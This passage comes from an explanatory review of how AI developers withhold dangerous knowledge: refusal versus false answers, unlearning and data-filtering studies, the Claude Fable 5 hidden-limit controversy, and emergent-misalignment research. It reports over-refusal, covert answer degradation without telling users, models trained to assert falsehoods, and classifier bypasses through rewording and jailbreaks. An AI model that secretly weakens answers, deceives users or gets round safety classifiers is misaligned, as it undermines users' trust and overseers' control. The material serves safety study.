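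But a false answer also deceives honest researchers who ask about dangerous subjects, and it may contain something true. The strength of each argument depends largely on whether the model still has the knowledge and on who controls its weights.

### When the model still has the knowledge

The argument against refusing openly is strongest when training has only hidden the knowledge, because someone who gets past the refusal may then get a correct answer. An attacker would have reason to try this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking skill.

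Wrong answers can also leak useful information. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) asked several versions of the language model Qwen2.5-14B WMDP-Bio questions without showing the answer options. A language model judged whether each reply was correct. Three judges also checked each reply for actionable detail, such as procedures, quantities or materials, and it counted as containing such detail if any of them found some.

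| Version | Correct | Refused | Incorrect | Actionable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 16.9% |
| Token inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% |

After NPO, only 2.5% of replies were correct but 16.9% contained actionable detail, so at least 14% of replies were wrong and still contained actionable detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answer is actionable, about 39% of replies contained such detail after either RMU or NPO, compared with 8.5% after token inoculation, Lee and colleagues' own method.

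These figures may overstate the danger. The judges looked for specific detail, which could be false. RMU and NPO also produce their errors by accident, whereas a developer who planned the false answers could have experts check them. Still, a developer can't assume that a wrong answer is safe.

The model leaked the least after refusal training, but it also refused 48.2% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 30.1% after token inoculation. In token inoculation, developers put a special token before hazardous sentences during further training, then teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company never supplies the token in normal use.

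Lee and colleagues measure how selective the refusals are with

$$\text{selectivity}=1-\frac{\text{refusal rate on benign questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

When the virology questions serve as the benign ones, this gives 0.49 for refusal training and 0.66 for token inoculation. In a separate experiment with 24 training runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (correlation 0.54).

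Rathi and Radford's filtered models only had to tell medical questions from everyday requests. Separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology is a finer distinction, and knowledge of the subject seems to help a model make it. But a model that retains this knowledge is still worth stealing. Lee and colleagues designed their method for models on a company's own servers, and it isn't meant to stop anyone who has the weights.

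### When the model never learned it

If a model lacks the knowledge, someone who gets past its refusal still can't get that knowledge from it. The best evidence that developers can come close to building such a model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biological threats.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 terms. The strict version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A lighter version did the same in that stage, but in the final stage it sent the suspect documents to a classifier, which let many of them through.

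People can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing scores 25%. Three other language models all picked the right option on about a third of the questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues took those questions out. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered one 34.7% and the lightly filtered one 33.9%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

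The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had withstood.

Filtering doesn't always remove so much. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline. A model that keeps much of its ability is more like one with hidden knowledge, so its developer has more reason to worry about what a refusal reveals.

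### Adding falsehoods to a filtered model

A developer who has filtered the data might still want the model to give false answers, in the hope of wasting an attacker's time or making the real facts harder to teach. O'Brien and colleagues tested the second idea. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite a collection of 24,453 documents on biological threats in two ways:

- The weak version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert.
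- The strong version kept the subject of each paragraph but filled it with references to high-school cell biology, so that the result was partly nonsense.

O'Brien and colleagues mixed these false documents into the final stage of training, then ran the same tests as before. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed slightly slower to pick up hazardous knowledge during further training. On the other tests, the false documents didn't help and sometimes made the models less resistant. They found no compelling evidence of a gain over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores for hazardous knowledge.

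This is odd, since models can't learn correct facts from documents that contain none. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents sounded enough like biology to familiarise the models with its concepts, which helped the models guess answers from superficial cues. If so, the higher scores don't mean the models became more dangerous, but the tests can't rule that out.

They also suspect that the false documents did not give the model coherent beliefs. Claude rewrote each document separately, so two documents might name different wrong hosts for the same virus. Inconsistent false passages caused a similar problem in Ye and colleagues' experiments on public figures.

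In a smaller but more direct test of false answers, O'Brien and colleagues trained chat models with 1.7 billion parameters to respond to harmful requests with instructions that wouldn't work. This largely failed to stop people from getting harmful help, even though the scoring considered whether the instructions were correct.

### Why Anthropic's experiment succeeded

O'Brien and colleagues had expected a better result because of an earlier success at Anthropic. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous topics, including how to make the poison ricin. The model still refused to discuss these topics, but when the researchers got past the refusals, it almost always gave the false version instead of the true one it had learned earlier.

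The training documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model extracted key facts from the description, listed kinds of documents that might mention each fact, and wrote and revised many examples. The usual training set had 40,000 documents, all consistent with that description.

That consistency is probably one reason the results differed. Anthropic's researchers replaced a few topics with one story each, whereas O'Brien and colleagues altered facts throughout a field. The tests also differed. Wang and colleagues checked whether the model gave the false version, while O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it could pick out true answers and how well it resisted retraining. A model could pass the first test and fail the second.

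Even careful training doesn't always produce a firm belief. After Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers described both the cube law and the square law and asked which was more likely, it recognised that the square law was correct. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that this kind of training often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.

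Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether the answers would fool anyone. One false recipe for a petrol bomb consisted mainly of orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. It is harmless, but it would waste very little of an attacker's time. A falsehood that could mislead a trained biologist for weeks would be much harder to write, and much more dangerous to an honest one who believed it.

### When someone supplies the missing text

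A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in a document it is given. This takes reading comprehension, which the model learned from the rest of its training text. Filtering removes the facts about a subject but leaves this skill intact.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract.

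Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. It complements filtering, which only removes stored knowledge, by interfering with the model's ability to process text about the subject. But no combination of defences withstood someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool can read the same documents without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is reassuring if the person needs one fact from one abstract, but less so if the model can find hundreds of papers and work out how to combine them.

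If a model has search tools, "I don't know" may be true and still offer no protection, because the model can look up the answer. To withhold the answer, it has to recognise that the subject is restricted before it searches or before it uses what it finds. A filtered model may recognise a restricted subject as a whole but not its branches. A company could run a separate classifier on both the question and the pages returned by the search, since an innocent-looking question can lead to a hazardous page.

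Search also makes false answers harder to maintain. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that regularly encounters outside information may gradually correct its false beliefs. In the gravity example, a reliable web page could enable this by supplying the true description the model needed for comparison. A refusal that depends on recognising the subject doesn't have this weakness.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company controlling access to its model could keep hazardous but legitimate research in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working with trusted users. The model could then openly tell everyone else that it doesn't have access.

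### When anyone can retrain the model

With an open-weight model, a determined person can train away both refusals and false answers, and can delete any separate classifier. Protection against misuse therefore depends on how hard it is to restore the removed knowledge.

The computing needed to undo filtering is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and that undoing that paper's filtering would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. Restoring what the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, had lost took at most about $80 of computing.

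O'Brien and colleagues suspect that collecting good data would be the main obstacle for an attacker. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody has measured how much data it would take to restore a truly dangerous skill.

Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical text. With gradient ascent added, it took 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the model's main training data.

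They also compared gradient ascent with six alternatives on their smallest model. Two of these trained the model to copy a weaker model's predictions on medical text, which is roughly a redirect to a weakened answer. Gradient ascent, which specifies no substitute answer, gave the best balance between resisting retraining and preserving general ability. Neither this comparison nor O'Brien and colleagues' work with false documents suggests that a planned substitute makes an open-weight model safer.

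A model that gives false answers also gives them to honest people who download it. A hospital that adapted such a model might never discover which of the model's claims about biology were made up.

### What false answers cost honest users

Suppose that for every hostile question about a removed domain, m honest people ask one too. An honest person who gets a false answer relies on it with probability b and then loses L. One who gets a refusal loses r by having to look elsewhere. If the hostile person succeeds, the harm is H, and Δ is how much a false answer lowers the chance of success compared with a refusal. A false answer then does less harm overall if

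$$\Delta H>m\,(bL-r)$$

If m is 999, b is 20%, L is $200 and r is $2 (all invented numbers), each false answer costs an honest person $40 on average and each refusal costs $2. False answers therefore cost honest people 999 × $38, or $37,962, more than refusals for every hostile question.

For a fraud that would do $50,000 of damage, the false answer would have to lower the hostile person's chance of success by 76 percentage points more than a refusal would, which is hardly plausible. For an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, an extra reduction of about 1 in 263,000 would be enough.

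Large stakes therefore seem to favour false answers only if Δ is positive. If the knowledge is absent, a refusal gives the attacker nothing, and a false answer can reduce the danger further only by wasting the attacker's time. If the knowledge is hidden, a false answer might leak more than a refusal, as RMU and NPO did in Lee and colleagues' test. Δ would then be negative, and the same $10 billion would count heavily against false answers. None of these experiments measured Δ with people who were trying to cause harm.

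The losses from honest questions may also be much larger than $200. If one honest question in 10,000 led to a $10 million accident, such as a laboratory infection, that would add $1,000 to the average cost of a false answer. The required reduction for the $10 billion attack would rise to about 1 in 9,600.

A developer can avoid most of these losses by having the model refuse first and give the false answer only to someone who gets past the refusal, as in Anthropic's experiment. Honest people who accept the refusal never see the false answer. Some honest people still will, such as safety researchers who test whether the refusals hold, and they might wrongly conclude that the model has lost the dangerous knowledge.

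Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who use this training in a widely released model announce it, even if they don't reveal which facts are false. The announcement would warn researchers not to rely on the answers, and a hostile user would still have to work out which answers were true.

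## Visible and hidden limits in practice: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried something close to Wang and colleagues' compromise in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The company disclosed that the model would give weakened answers on one subject, but it did not plan to tell users when this happened. On several other subjects, the product openly passed requests to a weaker model.

Fable 5 had not lost any of the abilities concerned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for a few vetted partners. Anthropic limited Fable 5 at run time, while it handled each request. The case is useful evidence about transparency, but it can't show how a model responds to questions about a subject it never learned.

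### An open redirect to a weaker model

In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes the classifiers that guard Fable 5 as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice naming the model that had answered. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

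When a program used Fable 5 through Anthropic's main programming interface (API), the system by default blocked flagged requests and returned a reason for the refusal, with a category that software could read. Developers could send the request to another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback, which recorded the switch in the response.

So the same flag led to a visible redirect in the app and an abstention in the API. This seems sensible, because a person who sees the notice can decide how far to trust the answer, but a program that receives a weaker answer in the usual format might pass it on.

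Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for the user than a refusal. But passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 still weakened Fable 5 at cybersecurity, so that with its classifiers on, it did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks.

Those tasks didn't involve attempts to evade the classifiers. A separate programme paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief early test.

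### A covert redirect to a weaker answer

Anthropic treated the development of frontier language models differently, including work on pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and specialised chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card's original statement that the safeguards for this work "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

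The passage listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see. Steering vectors alter the model's internal activations, as in Li and colleagues' work on toxicity. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often in add-on modules, so a company can change the model's behavior without retraining all of it. A user who sees only the reply can't directly tell whether any of these methods is in use.

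Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that most of the affected traffic would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Unlike this hidden limit, the distillation safeguard was visible from the start. The two are easy to confuse because both are aimed at competitors. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also confuses the hidden limit with rerouting when it reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. According to the system card, rerouting came with a notice, and the hidden limit involved no other model.

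### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic wanted to limit this kind of work because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It acknowledged being unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but that does little to stop people who are willing to break the terms.

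After the release, Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

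A classifier might flag questions about training a language model on 10,000 chips. If a notice appears each time, someone can ask about 5,000 chips, then 2,000, then describe the project as a weather simulation, until the notice disappears. The developer therefore has to flag a much wider range of questions, including some from people who really do simulate the weather. Without a notice, someone trying to get past the classifier can't easily tell which wording worked, so a narrower classifier may be enough.

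The estimate of 0.03% leaves out a cost of this approach, which is the doubt it creates about other answers. Suppose that Anthropic weakens 1% of the answers a particular researcher receives. Suppose also that 60% of the weakened answers contain a serious error, compared with 10% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to work out what share of the bad answers result from the limit:

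$$\frac{0.01\times 0.6}{0.01\times 0.6+0.99\times 0.1}\approx 0.057$$

Only about 6% of the bad answers come from the limit, but the researcher can't tell which ones, so any error could be the result of deliberate weakening. A notice on the 1% of answers that are limited would remove that suspicion from the rest.

### What the critics objected to

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from both safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic and open-source researchers who object to its closed policies. The critics felt a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't.

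Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, distinguished visible limits from hidden ones in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert found the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. However, Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert could no longer trust Fable 5 for work on building models, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade these requests too.

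Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the technology would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on AI, and joked about a model "becoming a bit dumb" when a project on Alzheimer's disease reached its AI component.

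Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic had published the policy, so it wasn't entirely secret. But the passage was in a 319-page document, and even someone who had read it couldn't tell which answers were affected. The general announcement that Wang and colleagues recommend wouldn't identify the affected answers either.

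A notice would address Lambert's main complaint. It would partly help Neyshabur's medical researchers by letting them know when to look for another tool. It would not address Howard's objection, because a visible limit still keeps competitors from using the best model.

### The reversal

Anthropic changed the policy within two days of the release. The company apologised and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged as frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new policy.

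Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its argument that visible safeguards have to be broader. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it didn't fully restore trust. Willison was glad that the secrecy ended but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

This is fairly good evidence that expert users object less to a weaker answer when they know they are getting one. It is weaker evidence about the general public, since many of the critics worked in AI and had a professional interest in the restricted subject. Anthropic also withdrew the hidden limit too soon to show whether it would have slowed any of the competitors the company was worried about.

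### False positives and later changes

The other limits were inaccurate even though users were told about them. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. SC Media reports that security researchers had similar trouble. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM found that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

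Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a wording that gets slightly past the classifier will probably only get help with something in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

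Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the classifier. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

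Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It said the prompts had elicited only routine defensive work within the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Biology requests are difficult to divide into safe and dangerous ones because the same work can be used to help or harm people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't easily distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner when the only evidence is a request to isolate the toxin.

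In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, asked experts for feedback and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology-related requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

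Changes to the cybersecurity safeguards followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect these safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. Some of that reduction came from Anthropic now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though the system still sent exploit-writing requests to an Opus model.

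A fair comparison of the old and new biology classifiers would need the share of dangerous requests that each one misses as well as the share of harmless requests that it flags. A drop in fallbacks isn't enough to show that the new classifier is better, because a classifier that never flagged anything would cause no fallbacks at all. Anthropic checked that the new one still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give a rate.

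Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes a single underlying model with two levels of safeguards. To get round Fable's limits, organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

### Putting the flag outside the model

A separate classifier would be especially useful for a model with a removed domain, because developers can train the classifier on the text they withheld from the main model. They could also write the notice in advance: "This model was not trained on medicine, so a different model is answering." Users would then learn about the gap without the main model having to detect it.

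This arrangement is also easier to change than the model itself. Anthropic retrained a classifier so that Fable 5 could answer everyday health questions. If it had filtered biology out of the training data instead, it would have had to teach the main model the missing material. Run-time limits can also differ between users, as they do for Fable and Mythos, so a trusted researcher can be given access to a subject that is blocked for others. This wouldn't be possible if the model had never learned the subject.

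Whether a fallback makes sense depends on why the developer removed the subject. If the developer wanted to keep the main model specialised, passing medical questions to a model that knows medicine would help the person with dry lips. If the developer removed the subject because competent answers would be dangerous, a fallback that gave such answers would defeat the purpose, and an open abstention would be better.

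Anthropic's reason for secrecy is also much weaker when the knowledge has really been removed. An attacker then gains little by getting past the flag, so the developer can show a notice each time without needing such a wide safety margin. If the flag misses an honest user's question, the user could still get a confident wrong answer, such as the claim that bullying causes botulism, so the developer should also train the main model to abstain.

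That training matters more if the developer releases the weights. A person who runs the model without the classifier would not see the notice, and would learn about the missing subject only from the model's replies or its documentation.

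## Does either habit spread beyond the removed domain?

Training a model to abstain on medical questions can change how it answers questions about history. A set of training examples usually fits more than one rule, so the model may learn a broader or different rule than the developer intended, which researchers call misgeneralisation.

Suppose every training example pairs a medical question with "I don't know". A model can fit these examples perfectly by abstaining only on medicine or by abstaining on every short factual question, so abstention might spread into over-refusal. If redirection examples pair medical questions with false answers, the model might learn to be wrong only about medicine, or it might learn to mislead people in general.

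### How "I don't know" spreads

Over-refusal is likely when the questions to forget look like the questions to keep. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 well-known people by training it on refusals. In the same run, they trained it on its usual answers about 20 other people. They then tested it on 20 people from neither group and gave it general tests.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with answer preservation |
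|---|---|---|---|
| Other well-known people (score from 0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Trivia | 51.1% | 24.8% | 33.6% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 63.8% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.5% | 74.5% | 73.2% |

In the first row, the model treated the people it should remember almost like the ones it should forget. Its score of 0.00 doesn't mean that every answer was useless, because the score combines several measures and falls to zero when any one of them is near zero. The damage was greatest on questions that resembled the training examples. Yuan and colleagues suspect that performance on trivia dropped because its short questions and answers have the same format as the forget set.

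Training on the right answers didn't stop refusal from spreading. In experiments on invented authors, refusal training hardly changed the probability of the original answers, yet the model refused most questions about the authors it was meant to remember. The probability measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can stay high even when the model no longer begins the answer.

The remedy, answer preservation, compares the two replies directly. Write r for the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of the right answer to a retained question. The loss comes to

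$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Training on this loss makes the refusal less likely and the right answer more likely, with a strength of r^β/(1+r^β). With β at 1, the strength is about 0.01 while the right answer is 100 times as likely as the refusal, and 0.5 once the two are equally likely. The loss therefore does little until a refusal starts to take over.

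It barely changed how well the model forgot the 20 people and restored most of what the model could say about other people, but it recovered only about a third of the loss on trivia.

When Chen and colleagues left the retained examples out of FASD, their method for teaching forgetting and refusal together, the model refused 100% of the questions about people it was meant to remember. With the full method, it refused 1.16%. The version without retained examples scored slightly better on forgetting and refusal quality, so a developer who tested only the removed domain would have preferred it.

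The retained examples also have to cover more than the neighbouring subjects. Yuan and colleagues removed invented authors from a model a tenth at a time until only a tenth remained. Answer preservation still protected the model's answers about the remaining authors, but its general knowledge declined as the number of retained examples shrank. Adding unrelated examples from a general collection of instructions largely fixed this.

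### When abstention doesn't spread far enough

A model can also learn a rule that is too narrow. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model half of whose training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. In testing without the instruction, its accuracy on those questions fell to zero. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer supplies before the user's first message.

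Gu and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary experiments with refusal training. The model tended to link particular wordings to "I don't know" and often failed to refuse when they reworded the question. The same training can therefore make a model refuse questions about people it should still know and answer reworded questions about the person it was meant to forget. Developers need to test both neighbouring subjects and new wordings of the forgotten questions.

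There is less evidence that refusal training makes a model dishonest outside the removed domain. It lowered how often Zephyr's answers to common-sense questions agreed with the model's own later checks, from 89.63% after RMU alone to 83.00%. But it also raised the model's score for resisting misleading examples in a prompt from 51.60% to 67.47%.

### Wrong answers in one field

The fear about redirection comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave badly in one narrow field makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

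In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and used GPT-4o to write three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions.

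Training on wrong answers in every field led to misaligned replies, defined as those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so the wrong content caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself.

The researchers found a feature inside the model that is active on the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Imitating a bad character is, in their account, an easy way to predict bad advice about cars, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as robbing banks.

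The effect also occurs in models not made by OpenAI. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Afterwards, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned. The rate varied a lot between questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data.

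A developer who adds a redirect would normally mix the substitute answers with good answers on other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that this helps, but misalignment still appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. They also repaired a model trained on insecure code by training it on only 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned.

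Such mixing may hide the problem instead of solving it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from someone bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data.

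Like the fish recipes, a covert redirect combines bad answers in one subject with good answers everywhere else. If it caused misalignment, the misalignment might appear only when someone mentioned the removed subject or something close to it, so general safety tests could easily miss it.

Some researchers doubt how solid these findings are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Repairs that had seemed rapid largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for reply length. These results are a reason to distrust exact rates, and a further reason not to rely on a quick repair.

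### Wrong answers that could hurt nobody

Unlike insecure code or bad medical advice, a wrong birthplace usually can't hurt people. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing harmless redirects directly. It fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on false answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports.

The false answers had five levels of wrongness. If the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer is Madrid, and a very wrong one is that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst errors. The pattern was similar in all four subjects, so training on false answers can cause misalignment even when the answers aren't dangerous.

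Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between what the model says and what it believes. After training, the model stated wrong answers in conversation but still gave the right ones a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. To examine this more closely, they chose 12 recent facts that the model knew and taught it a false version of each in one of two ways:

- In the instructed version, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and used its answers as training data.
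- In the immersive version, they had the model answer from within a consistent alternative world where the falsehood was true.

The instructions were removed before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the instructed version, those that still believed the true fact more strongly were more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions). Training on the true versions caused no increase in misalignment. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the false data, so a developer couldn't rely on such a filter to spot the risk.

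The two studies got opposite results for subtle errors. OpenAI's researchers found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that mild errors caused far less. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd replies, which OpenAI's researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

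The worst case for a developer planning a redirect would be a model that still knows a subject and learns to state falsehoods about it. A consistent false story should cause less misalignment, but it works by making the model believe the falsehood, which also makes it harder for an honest user to get the truth. If the developer has already removed the knowledge, a false answer contradicts less of what the model knows, so the conflict might not arise. Nobody has tested that directly, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test facts from after the model's training.

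None of this shows that generic answers cause misalignment. "Drink some water and get some rest" is vague but not false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues distinguish training a model to deflect or withhold information from training it on false facts, and they leave deflection and withholding to future work. OpenAI's correct-advice models are mildly reassuring because true answers did no harm, but those answers were helpful rather than evasive.

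Training a model to redirect can make it state falsehoods, even when the substitute answers use generic words. For example, the method in *Who's Harry Potter?* led a model to describe Harry as a British actor. Developers should therefore check substitute answers for truth as well as harm.

### Unlearning refusals instead of knowledge

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) removed refusals, not knowledge, although the title of their paper, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, suggests that removing a domain can make a model misaligned. They collected two chatbots' refusals of requests about cybersecurity and used a method called NPO to make those refusals less likely, so that the models would comply. In a second experiment they did the same with a category they call "safety", using prompts from published safety benchmarks.

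"Emergent misalignment" here means that the models also refused fewer requests on other subjects. Removing Mistral-7B's cybersecurity refusals cut its refusal rate on that subject from 67% to 6%, as intended, but also cut its rate on safety from 94% to 64%. Removing its safety refusals instead did more damage. Its refusal rate fell to 37% on safety, to 10% on cybersecurity, and from 96.5% to 39.5% on questions that invite religious bias.

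The spread roughly matched how much the subjects already overlapped inside the model. Before any unlearning, Mistral's internal direction for safety was similar to its activations on all the other subjects, while its direction for cybersecurity was similar mainly to its activations on safety.

Retained examples, in this case refusals from the other subjects, also helped when Mushtaq and colleagues added them to the training. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity returned to 69.5%, but its rate on religious bias recovered only to 56.5%.

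These results suggest that refusals in different subjects depend on shared parts of the model, so changing one can change the others. This matters to a developer who wants a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to admit ignorance. The results don't show that unlearning biology would make a model malicious.

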